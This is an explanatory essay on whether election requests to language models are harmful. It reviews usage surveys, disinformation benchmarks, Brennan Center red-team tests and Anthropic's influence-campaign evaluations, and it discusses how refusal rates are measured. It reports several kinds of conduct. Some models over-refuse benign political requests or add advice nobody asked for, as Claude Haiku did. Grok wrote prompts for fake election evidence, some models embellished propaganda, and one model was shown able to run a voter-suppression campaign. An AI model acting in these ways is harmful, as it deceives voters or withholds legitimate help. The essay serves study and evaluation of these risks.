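# Why election-related requests are hard to define as harmful for language models

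## What people ask language models about elections, and how a model can respond

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to reply to what people type. Some people use chatbots built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, for help with elections. They ask when the polls open, where a candidate stands on tariffs, whether a rumour about the count is true, or how to word a leaflet. The companies train their models to decline certain requests, such as for help making weapons, but the models decline few requests about elections.

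Some researchers have sent models election requests that they consider harmful, as in the DisElect study of election disinformation, and the models carried out most of them. Researchers disagree about what this shows. One reading is that the safeguards are weak, because companies that can train a model to refuse to give a bomb recipe have not made the effort to train it to refuse to write propaganda. The other is that the sets of requests are flawed, because much of what they contain is ordinary political speech of a kind that campaigns and activists produced long before chatbots, and there is no agreed line between informing or persuading voters and deceiving them. A low refusal rate (the share of requests in a set that a model declines to carry out) is therefore a measure of negligence on the first reading, but on the second it mostly reflects how the requests were chosen.

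### How many people ask, and what they ask

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about elections depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from mid-October, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Only 8% were using chatbots for information about those elections, though about half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) had found that roughly four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% got news from them.

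A poll for the Rainey Center, a US policy organisation, produced a similar figure, 9%, but two sources describe it differently. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives it as the share of respondents who planned to use language models for research on the midterms. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, from the pollster's newsletter, Anchor Change, gives it as the share of voters who had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. The second description is safer to use because it comes from the pollster. For midterm plans, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters thought it very or somewhat likely that they would use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The highest estimate comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the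 Carter Center, which found that 40% of adults used AI for election information.

European figures also vary. CSIS cites a British survey in which 9% had used chatbots for political information and 4.5% for help deciding how to vote, while 14.1% were open to doing so in future. In the Netherlands, one person in ten was likely to ask a chatbot for election advice. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, cite an estimate of up to 13% of eligible voters for the 2024 British general election. Anchor Change reports one in five UK adults for the May 2026 elections, but that figure includes AI search services as well as chatbots.

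Search probably matters more than these numbers show. In the Caucus AI poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Google often places an AI-written summary above its results, so many of those voters will read a model's account of an election without choosing to consult one.

The Fingerlakes1.com report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) breaks down what the 427 people in Pew's October sample who used chatbots this way wanted to know. Seventy-six per cent wanted candidates' positions, and 71% wanted to check things they had heard elsewhere. Forty per cent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share wanted information about registration, polling places or postal voting. Forty per cent of 8% is about 3% of all US adults, not far from the British 4.5%.

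*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of actual conversations, one from Grok and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and questions of fact ("when is the election?") far outnumbered requests for a judgement ("which candidate should I vote for?"). These results don't contradict the Pew survey, because Pew counted people who had done something at least once, whereas Nagler counted queries.

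### Eight sample requests

Surveys of voters miss a good part of what the dispute is about, because campaigns, activists and people who mean to deceive also use the models. Eight requests span the range:

- (A) Where do I vote, and what ID do I need?
- (B) Weren't the mail ballots in my state faked last time?
- (C) Make a protest flyer criticising the president.
- (D) Which candidate should I vote for?
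- (E) Write a speech for my candidate.
- (F) Write 500 texts for my candidate, each for a different group of voters.
- (G) Write a letter to the newspaper from a retired nurse, saying she has switched candidates. (The nurse does not exist.)
- (H) Write a text telling people that the vote has moved to Wednesday. (It has not.)

The question about polling places and ID (A) asks for civic information, meaning the facts a person needs to take part in an election and facts about how officials run the vote and count it. The question about faked ballots (B) also asks for civic information, but it contains an accusation. The flyer (C), the speech (E) and the 500 texts are advocacy, meaning speech for or against a candidate, party, government or ballot measure. The false message about Wednesday (H) would keep people from voting by deceiving them, which researchers call demobilisation. Hardly anyone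 defends the false message, and the arguments are about the other requests on the list.

### What a model can do with a request

A model can comply with an election-related request, such as writing a speech or giving voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who was torn over the mayoral primary and wanted to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. When she asked Claude for advice, it first gave her links to voter guides and descriptions of each race. It then advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

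A model can comply and add a correction or a caveat. This is the natural response to the question about faked mail ballots, because a bare refusal would leave the questioner's belief unchanged or perhaps strengthen it. Bode and Groome report that Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice tested six chatbots on election conspiracy theories, among other things, and found their rejection of the theories promising.

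A model can redirect the user to an official source. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on common voter questions. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its replies about the nearest polling place, and in 33.6% of its replies to the other questions. No chatbot can work out the nearest polling place without an address, so it can offer little else in reply to that question. Anthropic has Claude send people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works.

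A model can also refuse, either outright, by declining the task and saying so, or softly, by avoiding the task without saying so. A soft refusal might change the subject or give both sides when the user asked for one, as when a user asks for a flyer against the president and gets a balanced essay on his record. Both kinds count as over-refusal when the request was legitimate.

In practice these categories overlap, most clearly in voting advice. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 users put questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, 2 contained an outright endorsement. The other 574 are harder to classify. If a voter cares most about the cost of living, a reply that sets out two candidates' records on it may be just what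 she needs, but it may also avoid her question. Many people would prefer the indirect reply. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of US adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

A similar puzzle arises in search. In early February 2026, while States United was collecting data, Google began to replace its written summaries on many election queries with a list of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words, while the new replies had nine words and the list. Spot checks on the same days suggested that other topics still got summaries. The change could be called a redirect, since the number of links per reply rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but it also removed the prose that had pointed to official sites in more than half of the earlier replies. A user who has never seen the summaries cannot know that Google has stopped showing them.

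### Where developers set the behaviour

A chatbot's reply depends on several decisions by its developer. Training gives the model its general tendencies, including which requests it tends to decline. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's words. Automatic filters are separate programs that scan requests or replies and block some of them. The usage policy is the developer's published rules on what people may do with its products. The developer can warn, suspend or ban customers who break those rules.

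A model asked for one letter from a retired nurse has only that request as evidence, but the company running the service can notice that a single account has ordered three hundred such letters from three hundred different nurses. So a low refusal rate does not by itself show that a developer has no defence against fake letter-writers, since the developer may catch them by monitoring accounts. That defence is unavailable when someone downloads a published model and runs it on their own computer, where there is no account to close and no filter unless that person installs one.

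Many researchers test models through an API, which lets software reach the model without the consumer product around it. Peters and colleagues, for example, tested how three models convey party positions, using a minimal prompt that cast the model as a helpful assistant. This is a sensible way to isolate a model's tendencies, but it leaves out the system instructions, search tools and memory of past conversations that, as the Algorithms+Elections Project points out, come with the products people actually use. In the Princeton audit, one Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked ChatGPT about the Senate race. It answered neutrally with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The average effect of memory was small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale of partisan slant, but both of the outright endorsements came with memory on.

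Developers also choose where a chatbot gets its facts. Anchor Change reports that OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to get information on US voting logistics from Democracy Works starting in autumn 2026, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. For questions about polling places and ID, this kind of arrangement probably does more good than any refusal rule.

### Why the text of a request is often not enough

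Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because of their content. Accuracy makes them more dangerous, it doesn't matter who appears to have written them, and a single copy in the wrong hands is enough. Some requests are borderline, such as chemistry students' questions, but a developer can write a rule about the content and test whether the model follows it. With most election requests, the harm depends instead on whether the text is true, who is really speaking, how many copies are distributed and what people do with them. The model can often check whether the text is true, but it can rarely check the other three.

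Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it, while disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody makes or spreads in order to deceive. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* makes the same distinction and gives an example of harm without intent: before the Scottish election of May 2026, chatbots answered 34% of researchers' questions incorrectly, and the errors included a wrong election date. A chatbot that gives an honest voter the wrong date produces much the same false statement as one that writes a text message with a false date for someone trying to trick voters. Refusing would stop the trickster, but it would leave the honest voter without an answer, when she needs a chatbot with better data.

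Checking the factual claims in the nurse's letter would not show whether it is fake. A real nurse who had changed her mind and wanted help putting that into words could end up with the same letter, word for word, and every factual claim in both could be correct. The fake letter is deceptive because the nurse presented as its author does not exist, and the request doesn't reveal this unless the user mentions it.

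The 500 texts raise the question of scale, since any one of them would pass as ordinary advocacy and campaigns have long told pensioners one thing and students another. In the Rainey Center poll, according to Anchor Change, 43% found it acceptable for campaigns to analyse voter data with AI, but only 26% accepted personalised messages to voters. This is evidence that voters are uneasy about the practice, but it doesn't show that the messages do harm. The case changes when the sender is concealed. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, often through invented people or news outlets. Sending out 500 versions of the nurse's letter under 500 invented names would be an influence operation, even if everything except the names were true.

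Even the Wednesday text, the request on the list most like asking for a nerve agent, is not always harmful. An election office that has postponed a vote after a flood needs to send exactly that message, and a trainer teaching poll workers to recognise hoaxes might want an example. A model with access to the official election calendar can check whether the date is right, but it has no comparable reference for the flyer, the speech or the nurse's letter.

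## Studies that found low refusal, and the argument that safeguards are weak

People who blame low refusal on weak safeguards can accept that a model often has no way of telling a real nurse's letter from a fake one. Their case rests on studies in which researchers wrote the kind of prompts that someone out to deceive voters might write, sent them to many models, and found that most of the models did the work. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

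1. The prompts in these studies ask for harmful things.
2. A well-safeguarded model refuses requests for harmful things.
3. Most of the models carried out most of the prompts.
4. So most of the models are not well safeguarded.

Premise (2) would require companies to do no more than they already do about weapons. The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Critics who reply that the prompts are mostly ordinary political speech dispute (1). Others reject (2) because they think that developers can catch deceivers by monitoring accounts, that a correction often does more good than a refusal, or that no model can refuse these prompts without also turning away honest users. Complaints about outdated models, artificial test conditions and unreliable scoring count against (3).

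Norden and Harris (2026) argue in *The Second AI Election* that tests of six popular models show how easily people can get round the election safeguards.

### DisElect

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, August 2024) presents DisElect, a set of 2,200 prompts that the researchers called malicious and 50 that they called benign. They worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London and took the point of view of someone running a disinformation operation in Britain. The imagined operation begins with a news article that makes a false claim. Fake social media accounts then spread the article, post complaints about the news, and reply in agreement to one another. The researchers wrote templates for these four stages and filled in the blanks with towns, politicians and claims.

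Half of the prompts contain claims that the voting date in a particular town is changing to 26 July, that residents can vote at any polling station in the country, and that fingerprints or library cards are valid voter ID. The other half contain claims about 50 real Members of Parliament. These claims are that the MP has been accused of misusing campaign funds, is being investigated for colluding with China, has been arrested for drug possession, or has approved a new nuclear power station in the constituency. The complaints and replies have left-wing and right-wing versions.

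Which of these might a campaign volunteer also send? Multiplying out the templates shows what the 2,200 prompts consist of:

| What the prompt asks for | Number of prompts | Might an honest volunteer send it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article, post or reply built on a false claim about how to vote | 1,000 | Only by mistake |
| An article, post or reply about alleged wrongdoing by a named MP | 750 | Yes, if the allegation were real |
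| An article, post or reply about an MP approving a power station | 250 | Yes, if the MP had done so |
| A profile for a left-wing or right-wing resident of a named town | 200 | Yes |

Premise (1) holds for the voting prompts. A volunteer who had heard a false rumour might ask in good faith for a post complaining that her town's vote had moved, but a correction would serve her better. The premise is harder to defend for the allegations. Parties often attack their opponents over real investigations, and a volunteer whose MP really was under investigation could send the same prompt, word for word. The request is harmful because Williams and colleagues made the allegation up, but nobody could tell that from the prompt. A volunteer might well ask for a profile, too, if she were setting up an account for herself.

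Williams and colleagues write that much of the material looks innocuous and is not necessarily misleading, and they do not claim that models should necessarily refuse the prompts. Anyone who cites DisElect to support premise (1) is claiming more than they did.

The study tested the prompts on 13 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, to Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024. Only three models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused outright more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the set. Across all 13, outright refusals made up 12.4% of replies in the half about MPs and 6.8% in the half about voting. This difference makes the models harder to defend, because the case for refusing is strongest when a prompt contains a false claim about how to vote, and the models refused those prompts about half as often as the ones about MPs.

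Soft refusals were more common, at 17.5% for MPs and 21.4% for voting. Some of them probably reflect a lack of ability rather than caution, because the five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent replies combined, and those models were often too weak to do the task.

In DisElect, older models refused more than newer ones only within the same family, as with Llama 2, which refused far more than Llama 3. The oldest models in the study rarely refused outright. Size may matter as much as age, since Williams and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model about five times as large as their Llama 2 model, and Gemma refused more than Gemini 1.0 Pro despite coming out slightly later.

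Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of the 50 benign prompts as well as malicious ones, and Williams and colleagues present this as the general pattern. But Gemini 1.0 Pro refused malicious prompts and no benign ones, so models that refuse malicious prompts do not always refuse benign ones too. This exception is less impressive than it sounds, because the benign prompts were questions from people seeking information, and a model that refused to write any political post could still have answered all 50.

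The refusals also didn't match the harm very closely. The three models that refused often were all more likely to refuse when the prompt asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse requests targeting Labour MPs than Conservatives, and women than men. A false voting date is equally false in either political voice, so some of these refusals can't be evidence of a good safeguard.

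Most objections to premise (3) that concern the study's design fail. Williams and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the replies, and it made some mistakes. But on a hand-labelled sample of 100, it caught nearly all the refusals and wrongly added a few, so the true refusal rate was if anything lower. They also tried only one wording of each prompt and made no attempt to get round refusals, which suggests that a determined user would get more compliance. The study's age is a valid objection. It includes no company's current flagship and omits Claude altogether, so DisElect provides little evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

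### Whether the text would pass as human

Williams and colleagues also tested whether readers could spot the machine-written text, because compliance matters little if the result is useless. They recruited 2,340 people in Britain, 780 for each of three experiments. At each stage of the imaginary operation, each participant saw 15 texts from one model mixed with 15 written by people, and judged whether a person or a model had written each one.

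For nine of the 13 models, participants took the model's texts for human more than half the time. Llama 3's texts passed as human most often, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro's at 59%. Both models did better on average than the human writers whose texts appeared alongside theirs. The participants had an advantage over voters, because they knew that some of the text came from a machine and saw many samples from the same model.

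The models' texts were least convincing on the most clearly harmful topic, a false change to a local election date. Londoners took them for human 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about an MP. Even so, the texts cost so little to produce that they don't have to fool every reader. Williams and colleagues estimate that ten commissioned news articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month, while Gemini could write the same number for 30 cents.

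These experiments strengthen premise (1) a little, because they show that an operation could use the output. They don't show that anyone would believe the claims or vote differently because of them.

### InfoOps Bench and the spread between models

The objection about age doesn't apply to *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026), a test that adds new claims every week. The claims come from a system that collects about a million items a week from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. One language model scores each claim for how much harm it would do if it were false and widely believed, and another checks it against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The test uses only high-harm claims that the check did not find to be true. It covers state propaganda in general, not just elections.

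Each model gets four prompts per claim. They range from a plain request for a social media post to an elaborate prompt that casts the model as a news influencer or advocacy campaigner, and none mentions disinformation or where the claim came from. A judge model classifies each reply by whether it repeats the claim at full strength, makes it worse, waters it down or leaves it out. Quelle and colleagues count the first two as compliance and all other replies towards a score they call integrity, which ranged from 9.3% to 91.0% across 17 models from eight providers.

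Integrity is not a refusal rate. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every single time, so it never refused in the ordinary sense, yet its integrity was 55.5% because many of its posts weakened the claim or dropped it. The results for seven of the models show how much they differed in other ways too:

| Model | Passed the claim on | Made it worse | Flagged it as false or doubtful | Passed on harmless claims |
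|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 74.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 91% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 3.7% | 96% |

Given one claim, a small model from the French company Mistral added an accusation about turning deadly pathogens into weapons that wasn't in the original. The three Mistral models embellished claims in this way in more than 60% of their replies. A single figure for compliance would not distinguish these replies from ones that only repeated the claim.

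The wide spread between models is the best evidence that low refusal reflects a developer's decision. Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, relayed about one claim in ten, so a developer whose model relays most of the claims could have built one that relays few. If every model had relayed nine in ten, a developer could plausibly say that nobody knows how to do better. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The three Mistral models scored almost the same, although the largest is more than four times the size of the smallest.

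The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed 67% of the propaganda claims and 96% of harmless political ones, but only 18% of well-documented claims that were critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The model can therefore hold back on political subjects, but it did so far more often for well-documented criticism of China than for propaganda. Kimi K3's score should also be read with care, because its developer, Moonshot, blocks some prompts critical of China before they reach the model. Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship accounts for part of the caution they measured in both companies' models.

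Even if compliance is a choice, it may not be a bad one, because cautious models can also fail to relay harmless claims. The Claude models relayed only 70% to 72% of harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Haiku fell short partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Anthropic seems to have become a little less cautious since then, as Opus 5 relays 13% of propaganda claims, compared with about 3% for its predecessor. The tradeoff varies between models, however. GPT-5.4 Mini, an older OpenAI model, relayed 96% of harmless claims and 34% of propaganda, a wider gap than for any Claude model.

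One objection to the design is that the models had no web search, so they could hardly be expected to refuse claims about last week's news that they could not check. This objection to premise (2) has some merit, but none of the models had search, and the Claude models still flagged between half and four fifths of the claims. Another objection is that software did the scoring. Its verdicts on compliance agreed with human ones 92.3% of the time, so its errors are far too small to explain a spread of 82 points.

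The objection to premise (1) is more serious. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that Russian operations spread fabrications, such as the claim that President Zelensky bought a former retreat of Hitler's, but also the view that supporting Ukraine is futile. Many voters sincerely hold that view. Quelle and colleagues reply that a model that turns a state's talking point into a post contributes to the state's campaign, whether or not the claim is true. That may be right when the post is for a Russian operative, but the same post for a sincere voter is advocacy, and the prompts do not distinguish the two cases.

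### Requests that are malicious on their face

The doubts about premise (1) would mostly disappear if researchers used only requests that no honest person would send. Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *SocialHarmBench* by leaving out requests that could plausibly be innocent. Their 585 prompts include 81 on political manipulation and election interference, one of which asks for a plan to infiltrate and sabotage a rival party. They report combined results for these 81 prompts, without separating election interference from political manipulation.

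When Pandey and colleagues sent these as plain requests, Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled none of them by one of their two automatic measures. GPT-4o fulfilled about 2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 6%. Four smaller models with published weights fulfilled between 10% and 15%, and only Mistral-7B, at 49%, came near the compliance that DisElect would suggest. The abstract's figures of 97% to 98% for Mistral-7B are not for plain requests.

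Although the models and scoring differ, the contrast with DisElect suggests that many models refuse political requests when the wording reveals malicious intent. Critics of the argument that safeguards are weak will say this settles the matter, since low refusal elsewhere just reflects prompts that look innocent. Defenders will answer that people who run disinformation operations can also make their prompts look innocent, and that a safeguard offers little protection if it only works when they don't. Both points seem right, and the disagreement is over what a model should do with a request that an honest person and a liar would word identically.

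### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice at New York University tested what chatbots tell people about elections and what election content they will produce. It ran the tests between February and August 2026 and published the results that August as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Lawrence Norden, a co-author, described the work to Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

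The researchers posed as people drawn to election conspiracy theories, borrowing from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated pushing. Norden had expected trouble because chatbots tend to flatter their users and adopt their opinions. Some chatbots praised the user's patriotism while disputing the claims, which Norden thinks may make the facts easier to accept.

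The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation. In an example from *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude rightly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden says many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

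This part of the study is a problem for premise (2) as stated, because the chatbots did well by answering. The premise is more plausible when the user wants the model to make something deceptive, which was the subject of the next tests.

Here the researchers asked for help producing convincing evidence for the same conspiracy theories. All the chatbots gave some general advice. To test whether someone could do this in bulk, the researchers then asked for 100 prompts for image and video tools. Most of the chatbots refused, saying that they would be helping to spread disinformation. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest but wrote the prompts anyway, remarking that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs, Grok omitted the remark but still wrote the prompts.

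Most of the chatbots declined, which fits the pattern in SocialHarmBench, since a request for 100 pieces of fake evidence leaves little doubt about its purpose. Grok's reply supports the charge of negligence more directly than any refusal rate could. Norden guesses that Grok was relying on xAI's published instructions for it, which ruled out help with nuclear bombs, for instance, but did not mention elections. If he is right, xAI left elections out when it wrote the instructions.

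The image tools did worse. Every one the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo on official letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. Premise (1) is easy to defend for the memo, because it is a forgery no matter who asks for it. Some tools partly refused by making most of the picture but leaving out the incriminating detail, and some of the refusals did not hold.

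The study gives weaker evidence of how often this happens. Norden says each tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, which shows that the fakes are easy to get but doesn't give a rate. An older study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* (2024), tested popular image tools with 40 prompts and found that they produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. The two results can't be compared, so they don't show whether the tools improved in between.

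The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October 2026. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one of the six companies. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. The company that improved was evidently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes produced before.

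OpenAI's fix partly supports the argument that safeguards are weak, because it shows that a company can deal with the problem within months if it wants to. But it also shows how counting refusals can make safeguards look weaker than they are. ChatGPT mostly drew a cartoon of the memo instead of refusing, and a researcher who counted refusals would have recorded many of those replies as failures, even though hardly anybody would mistake the cartoon for a real memo. Ahmed still thinks an outright refusal may sometimes be best, because people can undo a partial one.

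Voters also can't count on a chatbot to recognise the fakes afterwards. Most of the chatbots failed to identify images as AI-made, even images they had produced themselves, and some attributed them to real events. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to put digital labels in the images their tools generate. Norden found that Gemini had begun to read these labels, but two months later *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots did not check for them.

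### Safeguards outside the model

The remaining objection to premise (2) is that account monitoring can substitute for refusal. Williams and colleagues raise this objection themselves for requests that could be innocent or malicious.

According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 made-up news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to write the stories and to invent the seven reporters credited with them. ChatGPT complied with these requests, and OpenAI detected the operation by other means, but only after legitimate outlets had published some of the stories.

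Monitoring doesn't cover models that people download and run themselves, so refusal might be expected to matter most for those models, but it is also easiest to remove from them. Pandey and colleagues found that tampering with a published model's weights made it comply with nearly every request. A developer that publishes its weights can train the model to refuse the Wednesday text, which will stop a careless user, but someone with modest technical skill can retrain it to comply.

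## What a refusal rate measures

The argument that safeguards are weak judges a model by how many requests it refuses. This relies on premise (2), that a well-safeguarded model refuses requests for harmful things. But a refusal rate also depends on who judged the requests harmful and which replies the researchers counted as refusals, and it doesn't measure the developer's safeguards other than refusals.

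Suppose researchers collect 100 election prompts and call them all harmful. Reviewers then go through the set. They agree that 60 are harmful, such as requests for forged memos and texts with false voting dates. They can't agree about the other 40, which include savage flyers and letters that may or may not have a real author. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

| What the model refuses | Refusal rate | Share handled correctly if the disputed 40 are legitimate |
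|---|---|---|
| Exactly the agreed 60 | 60% | 100% |
| Everything that mentions an election | 100% | 60% |
| The disputed 40 and 20 of the agreed 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Nothing | 0% | 40% |

The model that refuses everything about elections gets the highest possible score, even though it would also refuse harmless questions, such as when the polls open. The models in the first and third rows have the same refusal rate, but the one in the third row would carry out 40 requests that every reviewer thinks are harmful. If the disputed 40 are harmful too, the refusal rate is a fair measure, and the model in the first row has missed two fifths of the set. The refusal rates don't show whether those 40 are harmful.

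DisElect has the same problem. A model could reasonably refuse only the 1,000 prompts that make false claims about how to vote, and its refusal rate would be 45%.

### Scoring both kinds of request

A paired test deals with the model that refuses everything. It mixes harmful requests with similar legitimate ones and scores the model on both:

appropriate responses = (harmful requests refused + legitimate requests fulfilled) / all requests

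If a test has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a model that refuses everything has 50% accuracy, and so does a model that refuses nothing. A simpler measure subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones. Both models score zero on it.

Llama 2, the most cautious model in DisElect, makes a useful worked example. Williams and colleagues show the rates for individual models only in a chart. A law firm's commentary, Gilbert + Tobin's *Can AI win elections*, puts Llama 2's refusal rate at 67% for the prompts about MPs, which are half of the malicious set, and at 8% for the benign prompts. The difference is 67 − 8 = 59 percentage points. On sets of equal size, the share of appropriate responses is always (100 + difference) / 2, which for Llama 2 comes to 79.5%. But DisElect has 1,100 prompts about MPs and only 50 benign ones, and if the paired formula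 simply pools them, the result falls to about 68%, because the benign prompts hardly count. (Both figures assume that Llama 2 properly answered every benign prompt it didn't refuse.)

The 8% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it represents only four prompts. In the journal version of the study, Williams and colleagues explain that the models' stated reason for refusing benign questions was a lack of up-to-date information. If a chatbot has no information on who is standing, a response that says so is candid, and it seems harsh to count it as excessive caution. The benign prompts were also poorly matched to the malicious ones. A fair comparison would pair a request for a smear about an arrest with a request for a post about an arrest that happened, but DisElect has no such pairs.

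Researchers who study over-refusal have built better-matched sets. One of the best known, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it to check a model's refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two more sets that pair harmful prompts with benign ones, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, as well as OR-Bench, a collection of benign prompts likely to trigger refusals.

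*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, 5,914 of them benign, and tested six models on them. Recent models do so well on the classic over-refusal sets that scores are close to saturated and no longer separate good models from bad ones.

That is real progress, but it helps less with elections. Many over-refusal tests check whether an alarming word misleads the model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for instance, includes prompts that use "attack" in an analysis of an election campaign and "liquidate assets" in a discussion of venture capital. Nobody seriously thinks a model should refuse those. The requests for the flyer against the president and the 500 texts are worded clearly, but people still disagree about whether the model should help.

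The political pairs in *Safety for Whom?* show how much depends on the labels. The two prompts in each pair concern the same event or institution but ask for different things. *Safety for Whom?* labels requests for factual explanation benign and requests to advocate or persuade harmful. By that standard, a model should refuse to write a speech for a candidate. Training on pairs like these sharply reduced refusals of the benign political prompts, while the model still refused the ones labeled harmful at a high rate. So developers can train a model to treat explaining and advocating differently. They could presumably train it to apply a different distinction the same way, and success wouldn't show that either distinction correctly identifies harmful requests.

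### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a paired test of 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half are harmful requests, such as attempts to get election misinformation. The other half are legitimate requests, which here include requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which is consistent with one mistake in 600.

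These results are much better than one would expect from the DisElect figures. They also make it hard to argue that models can't refuse harmful election requests without also refusing honest users, at least on Anthropic's two sets of prompts.

A second test used simulated conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step, with fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. The scores are probably lower because a request that would look bad on its own can seem like a small next step in a long conversation. Anthropic adds that the models people use also have a system prompt and extra monitoring.

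The third test measured whether a model could plan and run an influence operation without a person prompting each step. With their training and safeguards in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. The company also ran the test without safeguards to find out what the models could do, and only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks.

This test first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results at release. The online summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns* explains that the model gets the tools of a simulated social media platform and has to deal with moderators and hostile replies. The two scenarios are campaigns to suppress voting and to polarise a country. *Section 8*, from the same set of summaries, gives Mythos Preview's completion rates as 59.5% for voter suppression and 42.1% for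 polarisation, against 54.4% and 33.7% for the older Opus 4.6. The older model therefore already had most of the skill needed to run a voter suppression campaign, and training and safeguards kept customers from using it.

Later results are more mixed. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 introduces a new set of multi-turn election conversations, on which Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, Opus 5 was still far from able to run an operation alone.

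In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range that the company associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Across all sensitive topics, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A refusal rate would record only the second result, and a single score combining both kinds of request could hide both results. On a test of 600 prompts, a score of 95% might mean that the model wrote 30 pieces of propaganda or that it refused 30 honest campaigners.

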